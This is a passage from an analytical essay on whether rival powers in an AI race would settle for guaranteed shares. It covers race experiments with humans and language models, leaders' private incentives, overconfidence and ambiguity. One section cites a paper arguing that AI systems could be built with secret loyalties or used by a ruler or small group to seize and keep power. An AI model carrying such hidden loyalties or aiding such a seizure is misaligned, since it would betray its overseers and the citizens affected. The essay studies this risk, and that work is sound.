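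The size of the risk mattered less than the researchers expected. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare only the two higher levels and found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, and about two-thirds of its participants were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

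The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a participant's choice. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind encourages people to choose Unsafe. In their fullest models, a participant who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was statistically significant when the model included the participant's first choice (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the same estimates suggest the opposite. In a simpler model, participants who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because people who often choose Unsafe tend to get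 ahead. The researchers looked at position only after their planned tests had failed, so they would need a new experiment to confirm the finding.

The payoffs help to explain why attitudes to risk mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the opponent always chooses Safe. A participant who always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. One who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright and earns 110.4, but with a 10% risk of losing everything, for an average of 99. With square-root utility over the payout, this gamble is worth as much as a certain 89 units, so even a fairly cautious person should take it. O'Neill's second objection applies here, because people can make a risky move without liking risk. Two players who always choose Safe each get half the prize, but neither can guarantee the other's half, and gaining a single half-step is enough to win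 the whole prize.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
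| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the humans but played differently. Pham and colleagues classified the games using eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of these patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fitted one of three cautious ones.

The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of human choices, and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the stated level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at the two lower risk levels, but only 2% of the time at the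 highest. Neither the humans nor Qwen, an open model examined separately, showed so sharp a change.

In races with three to five players, a sentence describing the company's executive had a large effect on the models' choices. When GPT-5-nano was leading, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the executive was near the cautious end of a six-level scale, and 63% of the time if the executive was near the bold end. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no effect. The models may be acting out a character they have been given, in which case their choices would reveal little about their own willingness to take risks.

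The models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on only one small model, Qwen, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Giving it the correct arithmetic for each move raised its Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. Other models may understand the game better, but similar choices by people and models are not evidence of similar reasoning.

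### From online subjects to governments

The human experiment shows that a race can draw in people who have no special taste for risk, which is evidence against the hope that cautious leaders would be enough to prevent one. It is much weaker evidence of how a government would choose between a guaranteed share and a gamble. Nobody offered the participants a binding settlement, and they had no way to negotiate one. The £2 prize was far too small for diminishing marginal utility to matter, so the experiment doesn't test the argument from abundance. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

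Governments have advisers and months to think, which might make them calculate more carefully than people taking a twenty-minute online survey. But the route to high office can select for risk-taking. A leader who rose through a rebellion, for example, has already accepted dangers that most people avoid. O'Neill reviews studies that gave students imaginary dilemmas and business executives fictitious memos. Willingness to take risks varied with age, position in the company and traits such as impulsiveness. People were fairly consistent within one type of danger, such as physical or financial, but not between types, so a leader's caution with money is weak evidence of caution in a war.

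In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2024) used a survey experiment to test how compromise, war and a foreign government's language affect public approval of an American president. In certain conflicts, approval depended on whether a division seemed fair. In those conflicts, a president who wanted to maximise approval would prefer an equal division of the disputed goods and would become risk-seeking if offered less. Aggressive language from the foreign leader made war more popular and compromise less valuable. The finding suggests that an equal share can become the reference point, though it leaves open how far leaders would gamble to stay in office.

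This would matter most for the weaker side in an unequal race. Suppose one of Moorhouse's two powers has a 10% chance of winning and uses the same values for gains and losses as before. It will settle for about 31 of the 10,000 units if it compares offers with today's 10 units, but will hold out for about 1,390 if it compares them with an equal share. If the favourite also compares offers with an equal share, it will accept slightly less, about 7,450 instead of 7,990, because anything above half now looks like a gain. A deal is still possible, but the surplus falls from about 1,980 units to 1,160.

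## When leaders gain more from dominance than citizens do

The break-even calculation treats a country as if it had one set of preferences. But a few people usually decide whether to race, and they may stand to gain or lose different things than the country as a whole. A leader can therefore have good reason to take a gamble that is bad for citizens, even if he has no taste for risk and does not judge outcomes against a reference point, as people do in prospect theory.

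### The bias ratio

The economists Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure this difference with one number. Let a be the leader's share of what the country already has, and a′ his share of whatever it wins. His political bias is

B = a′/a.

In their model, war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. If the countries are equally rich, a leader with a probability p of winning wants war when

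B × p × G > C + (1 − p) × G.

The left side is the expected spoils, weighted by his bias, and the right side is the expected loss. Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so a dictator who owns half his country and would take half the spoils has a bias of 1, the same as an ordinary citizen. An elected president could have a much higher bias, because Jackson and Morelli also count fame and power as spoils. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat can have a bias below 1.

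In one of their examples, two countries each have 100 units and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10 units, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A leader wants war if his bias is above 1.5, but an unbiased rival will pay him up to 10 units to keep the peace. A leader with a bias of 2 will accept 5 units, and one with a bias of 3 needs the full 10. A leader with a bias of 4 wants 12.5, so war follows even though both sides know the odds and could sign a binding treaty.

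More generally, if B₁ is the bias of the leader who wants war and B₂ is his rival's, no payment can prevent war between equally rich countries when

C/G < (1 − p)(B₁B₂ − 1)/(1 + B₁).

If the two biases multiply to 1 or less, the right side is zero or negative and some payment always works. Two unbiased leaders can therefore settle, and an unusually cautious leader can offset an aggressive rival's bias.

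A bigger prize makes the problem worse. If the winner takes 60 units instead of 40 and the cost of war stays the same, an unbiased rival can buy off a leader with a bias of at most 2, down from 3. Citizens may even deliberately choose an aggressive leader, because he can extract payments from other countries. Jackson and Morelli show that this can end in war if citizens must choose their leader before they know how large the spoils will be. Voters are in that position when they choose a government before anyone knows what AI can do.

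### Bias and diminishing returns

In Jackson and Morelli's model, leaders value wealth in proportion to its amount. If their utility is concave instead, a larger cut of the spoils matters less. In Moorhouse's example of two powers, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, while a settlement gives each 5,000. Suppose a ruler personally keeps 1% of what his country has after a settlement or a defeat, but 10% after a victory, because nobody can restrain him any longer. The table compares his break-even probability with that of citizens who share equally in every outcome.

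| Curvature, γ | Citizens | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.925 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

At a curvature of 2, the ruler's larger cut makes almost no difference, because 50 units already give him nearly all the benefit he can get from wealth. Abundance therefore gives a ruler who only wants to be rich little reason to gamble on dominance. His incentive to gamble also depends on whether he can profit from peace. If he could keep 10% of the settlement too, his break-even probability on the logarithmic scale would be 0.94, slightly higher than the citizens'.

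### Leaders with few supporters

Selectorate theory explains why some leaders keep more of the spoils than others. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) define the selectorate, S, as the people with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

A simplified calculation shows how these two numbers affect how much a leader can keep. Suppose a leader has a budget M, and a challenger promises to divide the same budget among a new coalition of the same size. If everyone in the selectorate has an equal chance of joining it, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of receiving M/W, which is worth M/S on average. The leader only has to pay each of his W supporters that much, for a total of M × W/S. A leader who needs 100 supporters out of 10,000 party members can therefore keep 99%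 of the budget, while one who needs half the selectorate has to give away half. Risk-averse supporters will stay loyal for even less, since defecting is a gamble.

A leader who needs millions of supporters can't give each of them much, so he has to rely on policies that benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, infer that democratic leaders put more resources into a war once it starts, because their political survival depends more on successful policy. A democratic leader might likewise be slower to enter an AI race but try harder to win it.

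### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who expects to lose power after a modest result may have little more to lose from a disaster. When such a leader takes a long shot to stay in power, political scientists call it gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, argue that the problem arises because citizens struggle to control a leader who knows much more than they do about a foreign conflict. Citizens who can judge a leader only by results may decide to remove leaders who fail. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting.

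Hidden information isn't necessary for this, however. In a model by Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, everyone knows the odds and the leader cares only about staying in office. The outcome of a conflict, x, runs from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. In the simplest case, each of n people in the selectorate supports the leader with probability x, and he stays if more than half do. His utility is approximately

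U(x) = Φ[√n × (x − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The curve is convex below ½ and concave above it.

With a selectorate of 200, a leader who accepts a certain outcome of 0.4 has an 8% chance of staying in office. Taking an even chance of 0.2 or 0.6, which has the same average, raises this to 46%. It would still be 46% if the bad outcome were 0, although the gamble would then be worse for his country than the certain 0.4. A leader with a certain outcome of 0.6 already has a 92% chance of staying, and an even chance of 0.4 or 0.8 would reduce it to 54%. The same leader would therefore gamble when behind but not when ahead, whatever his personal taste for risk.

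The stronger side could offer the weaker leader enough to keep him in office. In Goemans and Fey's model, it makes this offer if the weaker leader can survive with less than half of what is at stake. If he needs more than half, no division is likely to keep both leaders in office, so the stronger side prefers to let him gamble.

A thousandfold expansion allows both leaders to satisfy their publics if each public only wants to be much better off than before. But no amount of growth can satisfy both publics if each wants more than the other side gets.

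### What happens to leaders who lose

Losing office is much worse for some leaders than for others. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left office by their country's normal procedures suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed irregularly, as in a coup. International conflict had little effect on the risk of a normal removal but a significant effect on the risk of an irregular one.

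To put these figures into the break-even formula, assume illustrative utilities of 1 for staying in office, 0.6 for leaving it safely, and 0 for exile, prison or death. A leader who expects a normal removal after a modest peace and an irregular one after a disaster values the peace at 0.55 and the disaster at 0.12. If victory would keep him in office, he should gamble only if his chance of winning is above 49%. A leader who expects an irregular removal either way values both outcomes at 0.12, so any chance of victory is worth taking. A dictator secure enough to stay in office after a modest peace has no reason to gamble.

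Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, found a similar pattern across types of government. Only leaders of mixed regimes, which are neither democracies nor full dictatorships, were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether a defeat was moderate or disastrous. Democratic leaders usually face milder consequences, and dictators can often suppress opposition after a moderate defeat.

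The benefit of victory to leaders is less clear. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections after winning wars, and Goemans notes that earlier work found no significant effect of victory on how long leaders stay in office. Studies of whether leaders start conflicts to protect their own positions have also produced mixed results. Goemans suggests that this is because the incentive to do so applies mainly to leaders who fear a coup.

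### Germany's submarine decision

By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders no longer expected to win the First World War by continuing as they were. They also believed that a peace without gains would destroy the political order that kept them in power. Conservatives refused to share power with the Socialists, who had become the largest party in parliament before the war. The conservatives hoped to reward workers for their sacrifices with conquered land, and to avoid new taxes by making the enemy pay for the war.

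Germany's one remaining large gamble was to let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. The campaign might force Britain to negotiate within months, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the idea as an all-or-nothing bet with the country's existence. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked where he expected to be by autumn without the submarines. Germany's leaders approved the campaign on 9 January 1917, and the United States declared war in April.

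Goemans and Fey contrast this with Britain, whose leaders could reward the public by extending the vote, and did so in 1918, more than doubling the electorate. British leaders knew Germany might turn to its submarines, but still demanded terms they expected it to refuse.

Goemans and Fey deliberately chose a case in which the gamble arguably changed the course of history, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but not how common it is. The navy had also assured Bethmann Hollweg that the submarines would make Britain negotiate before American help arrived, and someone who believed that could have supported the campaign for the country's sake. The leaders' fears for themselves were only partly right. The Kaiser went into exile in 1918, but Paul von Hindenburg, one of the generals who had pressed for the campaign, became president of the new republic in 1925.

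### AI and the ruler's private prize

A ruler's personal consumption would be satisfied early in a thousandfold expansion, so his remaining reasons to gamble would be things like office, rank, a place in history and control over other people. Growth may not satisfy a desire for power. Suppose these goals make up a fraction h of what he cares about, and a settlement gives him a fraction v of what victory would give him on them. If a settlement satisfies his other wants completely and defeat is worth nothing to him, his break-even probability is

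p* = 1 − h(1 − v).

If h is 0.4 and a settlement adds nothing to a leader's rank or power, p* is 0.60, however rich the world becomes. If later generations would honour him half as much for making peace as for winning, and peace would give him half as much power, p* rises to 0.80.

AI could increase a ruler's private gain from dominance by making him less dependent on other people. Governments have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders and workers to produce something to tax, and this dependence limits their power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove much of that limit. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deployed. A small group could also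 keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for cyberattacks, persuasion and planning. Company executives could use the second and third routes, so they too could have a private stake in winning.

In selectorate theory, automation of this kind shrinks the winning coalition. In the simplified calculation, a ruler who needed only 10 supporters instead of 100, out of 10,000, could keep 99.9% of the budget. More importantly, citizens and supporters might no longer be able to remove him.

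Citizens and their ruler could then disagree about the race even if they agreed about all the risks. One of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers of racing is the end of democracy in the winning country. In the earlier example, where each danger has a 3% chance of occurring, even citizens of a country sure to finish first should settle, because their 91% chance of escaping all three is below the break-even probability of 92.5%. A ruler who would welcome the end of democracy needs to escape only the other two dangers, and he should race because his chance of doing so is 94%.

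But automation could also make a ruler more willing to settle. If AI made him impossible to remove at home, a modest result abroad would no longer threaten him, and he would not need to gamble for resurrection. The most dangerous period may be before this happens, when he can still lose office but expects victory to make him permanently safe.

### Guaranteeing the ruler's share

A settlement can include a share for the leader as well as for his country. In Jackson and Morelli's example, the leader with a bias of 4 wants 12.5 units, but his rival will pay only 10. If he owns 5% of his country and would take 20% of any spoils or payment, those 12.5 units are worth 2.5 to him personally. The rival could therefore keep the peace by paying him 2.5 units directly instead of paying 12.5 to his country. Jackson and Morelli mention direct payments as a possible extension of their model, but warn that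 these would not prevent every war.

Money would be a poor inducement for a ruler who already had all he could use. He might care more about safety after leaving office, which other governments have not always been able to guarantee. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet for crimes committed while he ruled Chile. Daniel Krcmaric finds that after the arrest, leaders responsible for such crimes became less likely to go into exile, and civil conflicts lasted longer. Prorok found that in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, leaders responsible for the war were less likely to make concessions and more likely to fight on to an extreme outcome. Both studies concern civil wars, where a defeated leader has to live among his enemies or flee, so the effect may be weaker between distant powers.

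Rulers who are already secure and rich have more to lose. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader's bias falls as he wins wars, because he owns more of what another war would put at risk. The leader with a bias of 4 would own almost 10% of his enlarged country after one victory, and his bias would fall to about 2.1. A guaranteed half of a vastly larger total could have the same effect without a war, if he expected to keep his part of it. If he could keep it only by making himself impossible to remove, his citizens would give up their power to replace him in return for peace.

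## Overconfidence about winning

A leader with no private stake in victory can still choose the gamble if he overestimates his side's chance of winning. His rival may be overconfident too. Whether they can still agree to guaranteed shares depends on how overconfident they are and how quickly their marginal utility diminishes.

Each party works out the smallest share it would accept from its own estimate of the odds. Suppose two risk-neutral parties put their chances of winning at p₁ and p₂, and the loser gets nothing. They will demand p₁N and p₂N, so they can settle only if

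p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

If one party believes it has a 70% chance of winning and the other believes it has a 40% chance, they want 110% of the total between them, and no amount of growth will let them agree on a split. But if each party would lose a tenth of the total by racing, whether or not it won, they could agree as long as their estimates added up to no more than 120%.

Concave utility can leave much more room for overconfidence. In the example of two great powers, with logarithmic utility and a stakes ratio of 10,000, each power prefers an even split unless it puts its own chance of winning above about 92%. Their two estimates can therefore add up to about 1.85 before either prefers to gamble. If the true odds are even, each power can overestimate its chance by 42 percentage points and still prefer half.

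The table gives the largest sum of the two estimates at which any division can satisfy both parties.

| Curvature, γ | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

The first two figures in the top row are below 1 because the loser of a race keeps one unit in addition to the winner's total, so the two sides' combined total is slightly larger after a race than under a settlement.

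These limits apply when the two parties are equally confident. The share a party demands rises faster and faster as its confidence grows, so when one party is more confident than the other, they can overestimate their chances by less in total before no split satisfies both. On the logarithmic scale, a party that puts its chance of winning at 99% needs at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units. Its rival will accept the remaining 880 only if it puts its own chance at 74% or less, so the two estimates can add up to at most 173%.

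Overconfidence also shrinks the bargaining range when a deal is still possible. If each power puts its chance of winning at 50%, the surplus is 9,800 units. The surplus falls to 6,830 at 80% each and to 2,038 at 90% each, which leaves much less to cover the cost of negotiating and policing a deal.

Misjudging what defeat would bring can do as much harm as misjudging the odds of winning. If two powers wrongly expect the winner to be generous, both may race when they should settle. Distrust also lowers the limit for an even split, from 1.85 to 1.48 if each power sees only an 80% chance that the other will honour the deal.

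### How overconfident people are

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that rivals usually disagree in this way before a war. In a passage that Slantchev and Tarar quote in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), he wrote that a crisis leads to war when "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. It can apply even when one side thinks it will probably lose, since two sides that put their own chances of winning at 70% and 40% disagree just as much as two that each say 55%.

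Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested the link between confidence and aggression in a 2006 wargame experiment. About 200 players predicted where they would rank among all the players, so accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted they would rank 60th on average, and players who avoided war had predicted 75th. Men tended to be more overconfident than women. The players who expected to do best also tended to do worst, although this may be because attacking was a poor strategy.

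A player who expects to come 60th out of 200 expects to beat about 70% of the others, and one who expects to come 75th expects to beat about 63%. If we treat these figures as chances of winning, the estimates of two typical attackers add up to 1.41, and those of two typical peaceful players add up to 1.26. Risk-neutral parties could not settle in either case. With γ at 0.5, the attackers would be right at the limit for a settlement, while parties with logarithmic utility and a large stakes ratio could settle easily. The conversion is rough, and averages hide the most confident players, even though a single party that is sure of victory can prevent an even split.

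A similar check on real commanders is hard, because one defeat doesn't prove that a general was wrong to expect a 70% chance of success. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to judge many predictions at once. If generals' estimates are accurate, they should win about 70% of the battles in which they expected a 70% chance of success. Nobody can check forecasts of who will win the AI race this way, because there have been no earlier races of this kind.

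If overconfidence leads to harmful mistakes, why is it so common? *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) suggests that it can be beneficial on average because it boosts ambition and persistence and makes bluffs more credible. Someone who claims a disputed prize gets it without a fight if the rival backs down, while someone who holds back gets nothing, even if they would have won. When the prize is large compared with the harm from a fight, wrongly holding back is the worse mistake, and overconfidence makes it less likely. The argument also requires contestants to be unsure of each other's strength, as *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) notes in its summary.

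Overconfidence can be beneficial on average over many small contests, yet ruinous in one that happens only once. An AI race could be a single contest in which a contestant loses everything, even though its enormous prize and uncertainty might seem to favour the overconfident. The University of Edinburgh's summary of Johnson and Fowler's published study gives the 2003 Iraq war and the 2008 financial crash as examples of extreme overconfidence backfiring. We also can't assume that large organisations correct their members' errors. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study that simulated competing states, reports that groups and governments seem, if anything, more prone to such biases than individuals.

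### Can rational rivals both expect to win?

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that conflicting estimates of the chances of winning would not lead fully rational rivals to fight. It illustrates this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

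Suppose Alice rolls a 4. She would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two, so playing looks worthwhile. But Bob can reason the same way, and he will agree to play only if he has at least a 4. Against those numbers Alice can do no better than tie, so she should decline. Bob knows this, so only a 5 or a 6 is still worth playing. Once both players know that, a 5 is no longer good enough. Each would then play only with a 6, so any game would end in a tie, and neither would pay a fee for that.

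In the same way, a state that finds its rival ready to fight should conclude that the rival has seen something encouraging, and lower its estimate of its own chances. Fey and Ramsay prove that if two states start from the same beliefs, know that war is wasteful, and can each obtain a settlement until the last moment, mutual optimism will never lead them to fight. The result survives some kinds of irrationality, such as ignoring unpleasant information, but it can fail if the states hold false beliefs or start from different ones without good reason. The wargame players seem to have had this problem, since their predictions would have averaged about 100 if they had all reasoned well from the same starting beliefs.

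Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's model lets one state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They prefer a model in which one state makes an offer without knowing how strong its rival is. Suppose a strong rival has a 75% chance of winning a war, a weak one has a 25% chance, and war costs each side a tenth of what they are fighting over. A strong rival will accept as little as 65%, and a weak one will accept as little as 15%.

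The state making the offer can guarantee peace by giving away 65% and keeping 35%. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, it does better by offering 15%. It keeps 85% if the rival is weak and fights a war worth 15% to it if the rival is strong, for an average of 50%. It should take this risk unless it is more than 71% sure that the rival is strong. War occurs whenever the state is optimistic enough to take the risk and the rival is strong, even though both are rational.

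Fey and Ramsay object that once the rival refuses, the first state knows the rival is strong and would want to make a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the rival could also be moderately strong, the first state may still be hopeful after a refusal and make another offer that is too low. They add that a state that could always reopen talks would never need to concede anything, because it could keep the existing division by talking forever. In their rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay point out that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

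An AI race fits Slantchev and Tarar's assumption better, since a state can race without its rival's consent. But the state in their model is risk-neutral, and concave utility makes low offers much less attractive. Suppose one of the two great powers doesn't know whether its rival's chance of winning is 80% or 20%. With logarithmic utility, a strong rival would settle for 1,585 of the 10,000 units and a weak one for about 6. Offering 6 instead of 1,585 would add little to the first power's utility, and if the rival is strong, it would lead to a race that the first power would probably lose. The first power should offer 6 only if it is at least 97.7% sure that the rival is weak. Bluffing over the terms is therefore a serious danger between parties with nearly linear values, but a much smaller one between parties that would be satisfied with a share.

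A refusal to share is also harder to interpret than Bob's willingness to play. Alice knows that Bob wants the same thing she does, so his willingness can only mean that he has a high number. A power that turns down half of everything might be very confident, but it might instead value resources linearly or expect the other side to cheat. A rival that can't tell which of these is true has less reason to lose confidence in its own chances.

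### When better information makes a race worse

If false beliefs prevent a settlement, letting rivals see each other's progress could help correct them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this can make a race either less or more dangerous.

In their model, two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, but safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

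e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where m measures how decisive the race is. If two equally capable states make opposite choices, one spending as much as possible on safety and the other nothing, the careful one still has a 27% chance of winning when m is 1. When m is 5, its chance is below 1%. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because the states then know what will bring success.

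More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart, which lets both be careful, or that they are nearly level, which leads both to cut corners. The effect that encourages care is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. A preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) simulated one bitter rivalry and found that openness became more dangerous than secrecy once m, the measure of decisiveness, was above about 6.

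The states in this model cannot settle. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to describe such a race as bargaining over shares, because the winner's power could increase so suddenly. If a settlement were possible, rivals who discovered that they were level would have the most to gain from a deal, because the surplus is largest at even odds. That discovery also makes an open race most dangerous, so openness would be safer if the rivals already had a deal to consider.

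The model also shows why underconfidence can be dangerous. In the break-even calculation, a party that doubts it will win is more willing to settle, but without a settlement the same doubt can lead it to race harder. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany was close to having one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail.

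### Claims about who is winning

In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard forum that the United States led China in frontier AI by about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He also warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally give a similar figure, and described access to advanced chips as the clearest American advantage.

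Rankings of AI models suggest that America's lead is real but unstable. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in July 2026 on a measure of model intelligence by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile". American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models. If so, the rankings may overstate China's ability to overtake the models it has been learning from.

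To turn these figures into a probability of winning, we would have to know how much the gap could change before the race ends. Suppose the final American lead follows a normal distribution with an average of six months. If the standard deviation is also six months, the United States has an 84% chance of finishing first. If it is a year, the chance is 69%. A power with logarithmic utility should refuse an even split only if its chance of winning exceeds 92.5%, which would require a standard deviation below about four months. Assuming so little variation would take great confidence about a contest in which a leading Chinese model fell six places in two months. The chance of dominance is lower still, because finishing first might not bring it.

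Much of the talk about an AI race concerns the stakes rather than the speaker's own chances of winning. Volz and Metz write that both countries see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. President Putin's remark in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world was also about the stakes. A belief that the winner will take everything raises R and so makes a guaranteed share more attractive, and only a belief that one will win makes it less attractive.

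Speakers also have reasons to say things they don't believe. A company raising money benefits from seeming to lead, but when it wants lighter regulation, it may stress how close its Chinese rivals are. A government may exaggerate its lead to deter a rival, or its weakness to justify a larger budget. Because public statements can err in either direction, they are poor evidence of the estimates leaders would use when deciding whether to settle. Slantchev and Tarar's work on signalling suggests paying more attention to actions that would leave a bluffer worse off. Even these can be ambiguous, because a government might spend heavily on AI out of confidence or fear.

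Each side also has to guess what the other side means. In September 2026 Americans were debating whether to slow AI development. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on an article in China's Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both camps wanted to hold China back and preserve American dominance. State media have their own reasons to print this, so it doesn't prove what Chinese leaders think. But the side that is ahead can more easily propose slowing down, and the side that is behind may take the proposal as an attempt to freeze the lead. Drexler similarly warns in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that one side may see aggression in what the other considers reasonable hedging.

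An offer that also guaranteed the weaker side a share of the eventual total would be harder to dismiss in this way. A government that had promised its public victory could still find the offer harder to accept, because the public may see half of the total as a defeat, even if the government's analysts never believed the promise.

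## Choosing when the odds themselves are unknown

A party that knows little about its chance of winning may honestly be able to say only that the chance is between 20% and 80%. The break-even calculation requires a single number. Using the midpoint would treat this party the same as one that knew its chance was 50%, but many people treat those two situations differently.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice between known and unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. A person names a colour, draws a ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn whose contents they know.

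No set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Risk aversion can't explain the preference either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

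The preference breaks the rules of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Ellsberg, a military analyst who advised the American government on nuclear strategy, put choices like this to leading economists and statisticians. Several, including Savage, kept their preference after reconsidering. Ellsberg thought that such people acted as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, though they did not expect the worst. A few people preferred the unknown urn, and he considered them no less reasonable.

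### Judging by the worst plausible odds

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this caution into an exact rule, which they published in its final form in 1989. A person who knows too little to settle on one probability distribution considers a set of them, C. The value of an option is its lowest expected utility under any distribution P in that set:

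V = min E_P[U], over all P in C.

The person then chooses the option with the highest V. If someone thinks the unknown urn could hold anything from 20 to 80 red balls, a bet on either colour has, at worst, a 20% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if following this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Such a mixture can be a hedge. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains. A guaranteed share of the world's resources is a similar hedge, since a party guaranteed half receives the same amount whichever side would have won the race.

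Risk aversion comes from the shape of the utility function, while this caution comes from the set of probabilities, so a party can have either without the other. Suppose a risk-neutral party would win either everything or nothing in a conflict. If it knew its chance of winning was 50%, it would accept no less than half as a guaranteed share. If it knew only that the chance was between 20% and 80%, and followed the maxmin rule, it would accept any guaranteed share above 20%. This gives a total utilitarian a reason to settle that doesn't depend on diminishing returns, although further growth doesn't strengthen that reason.

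### When the settlement is uncertain too

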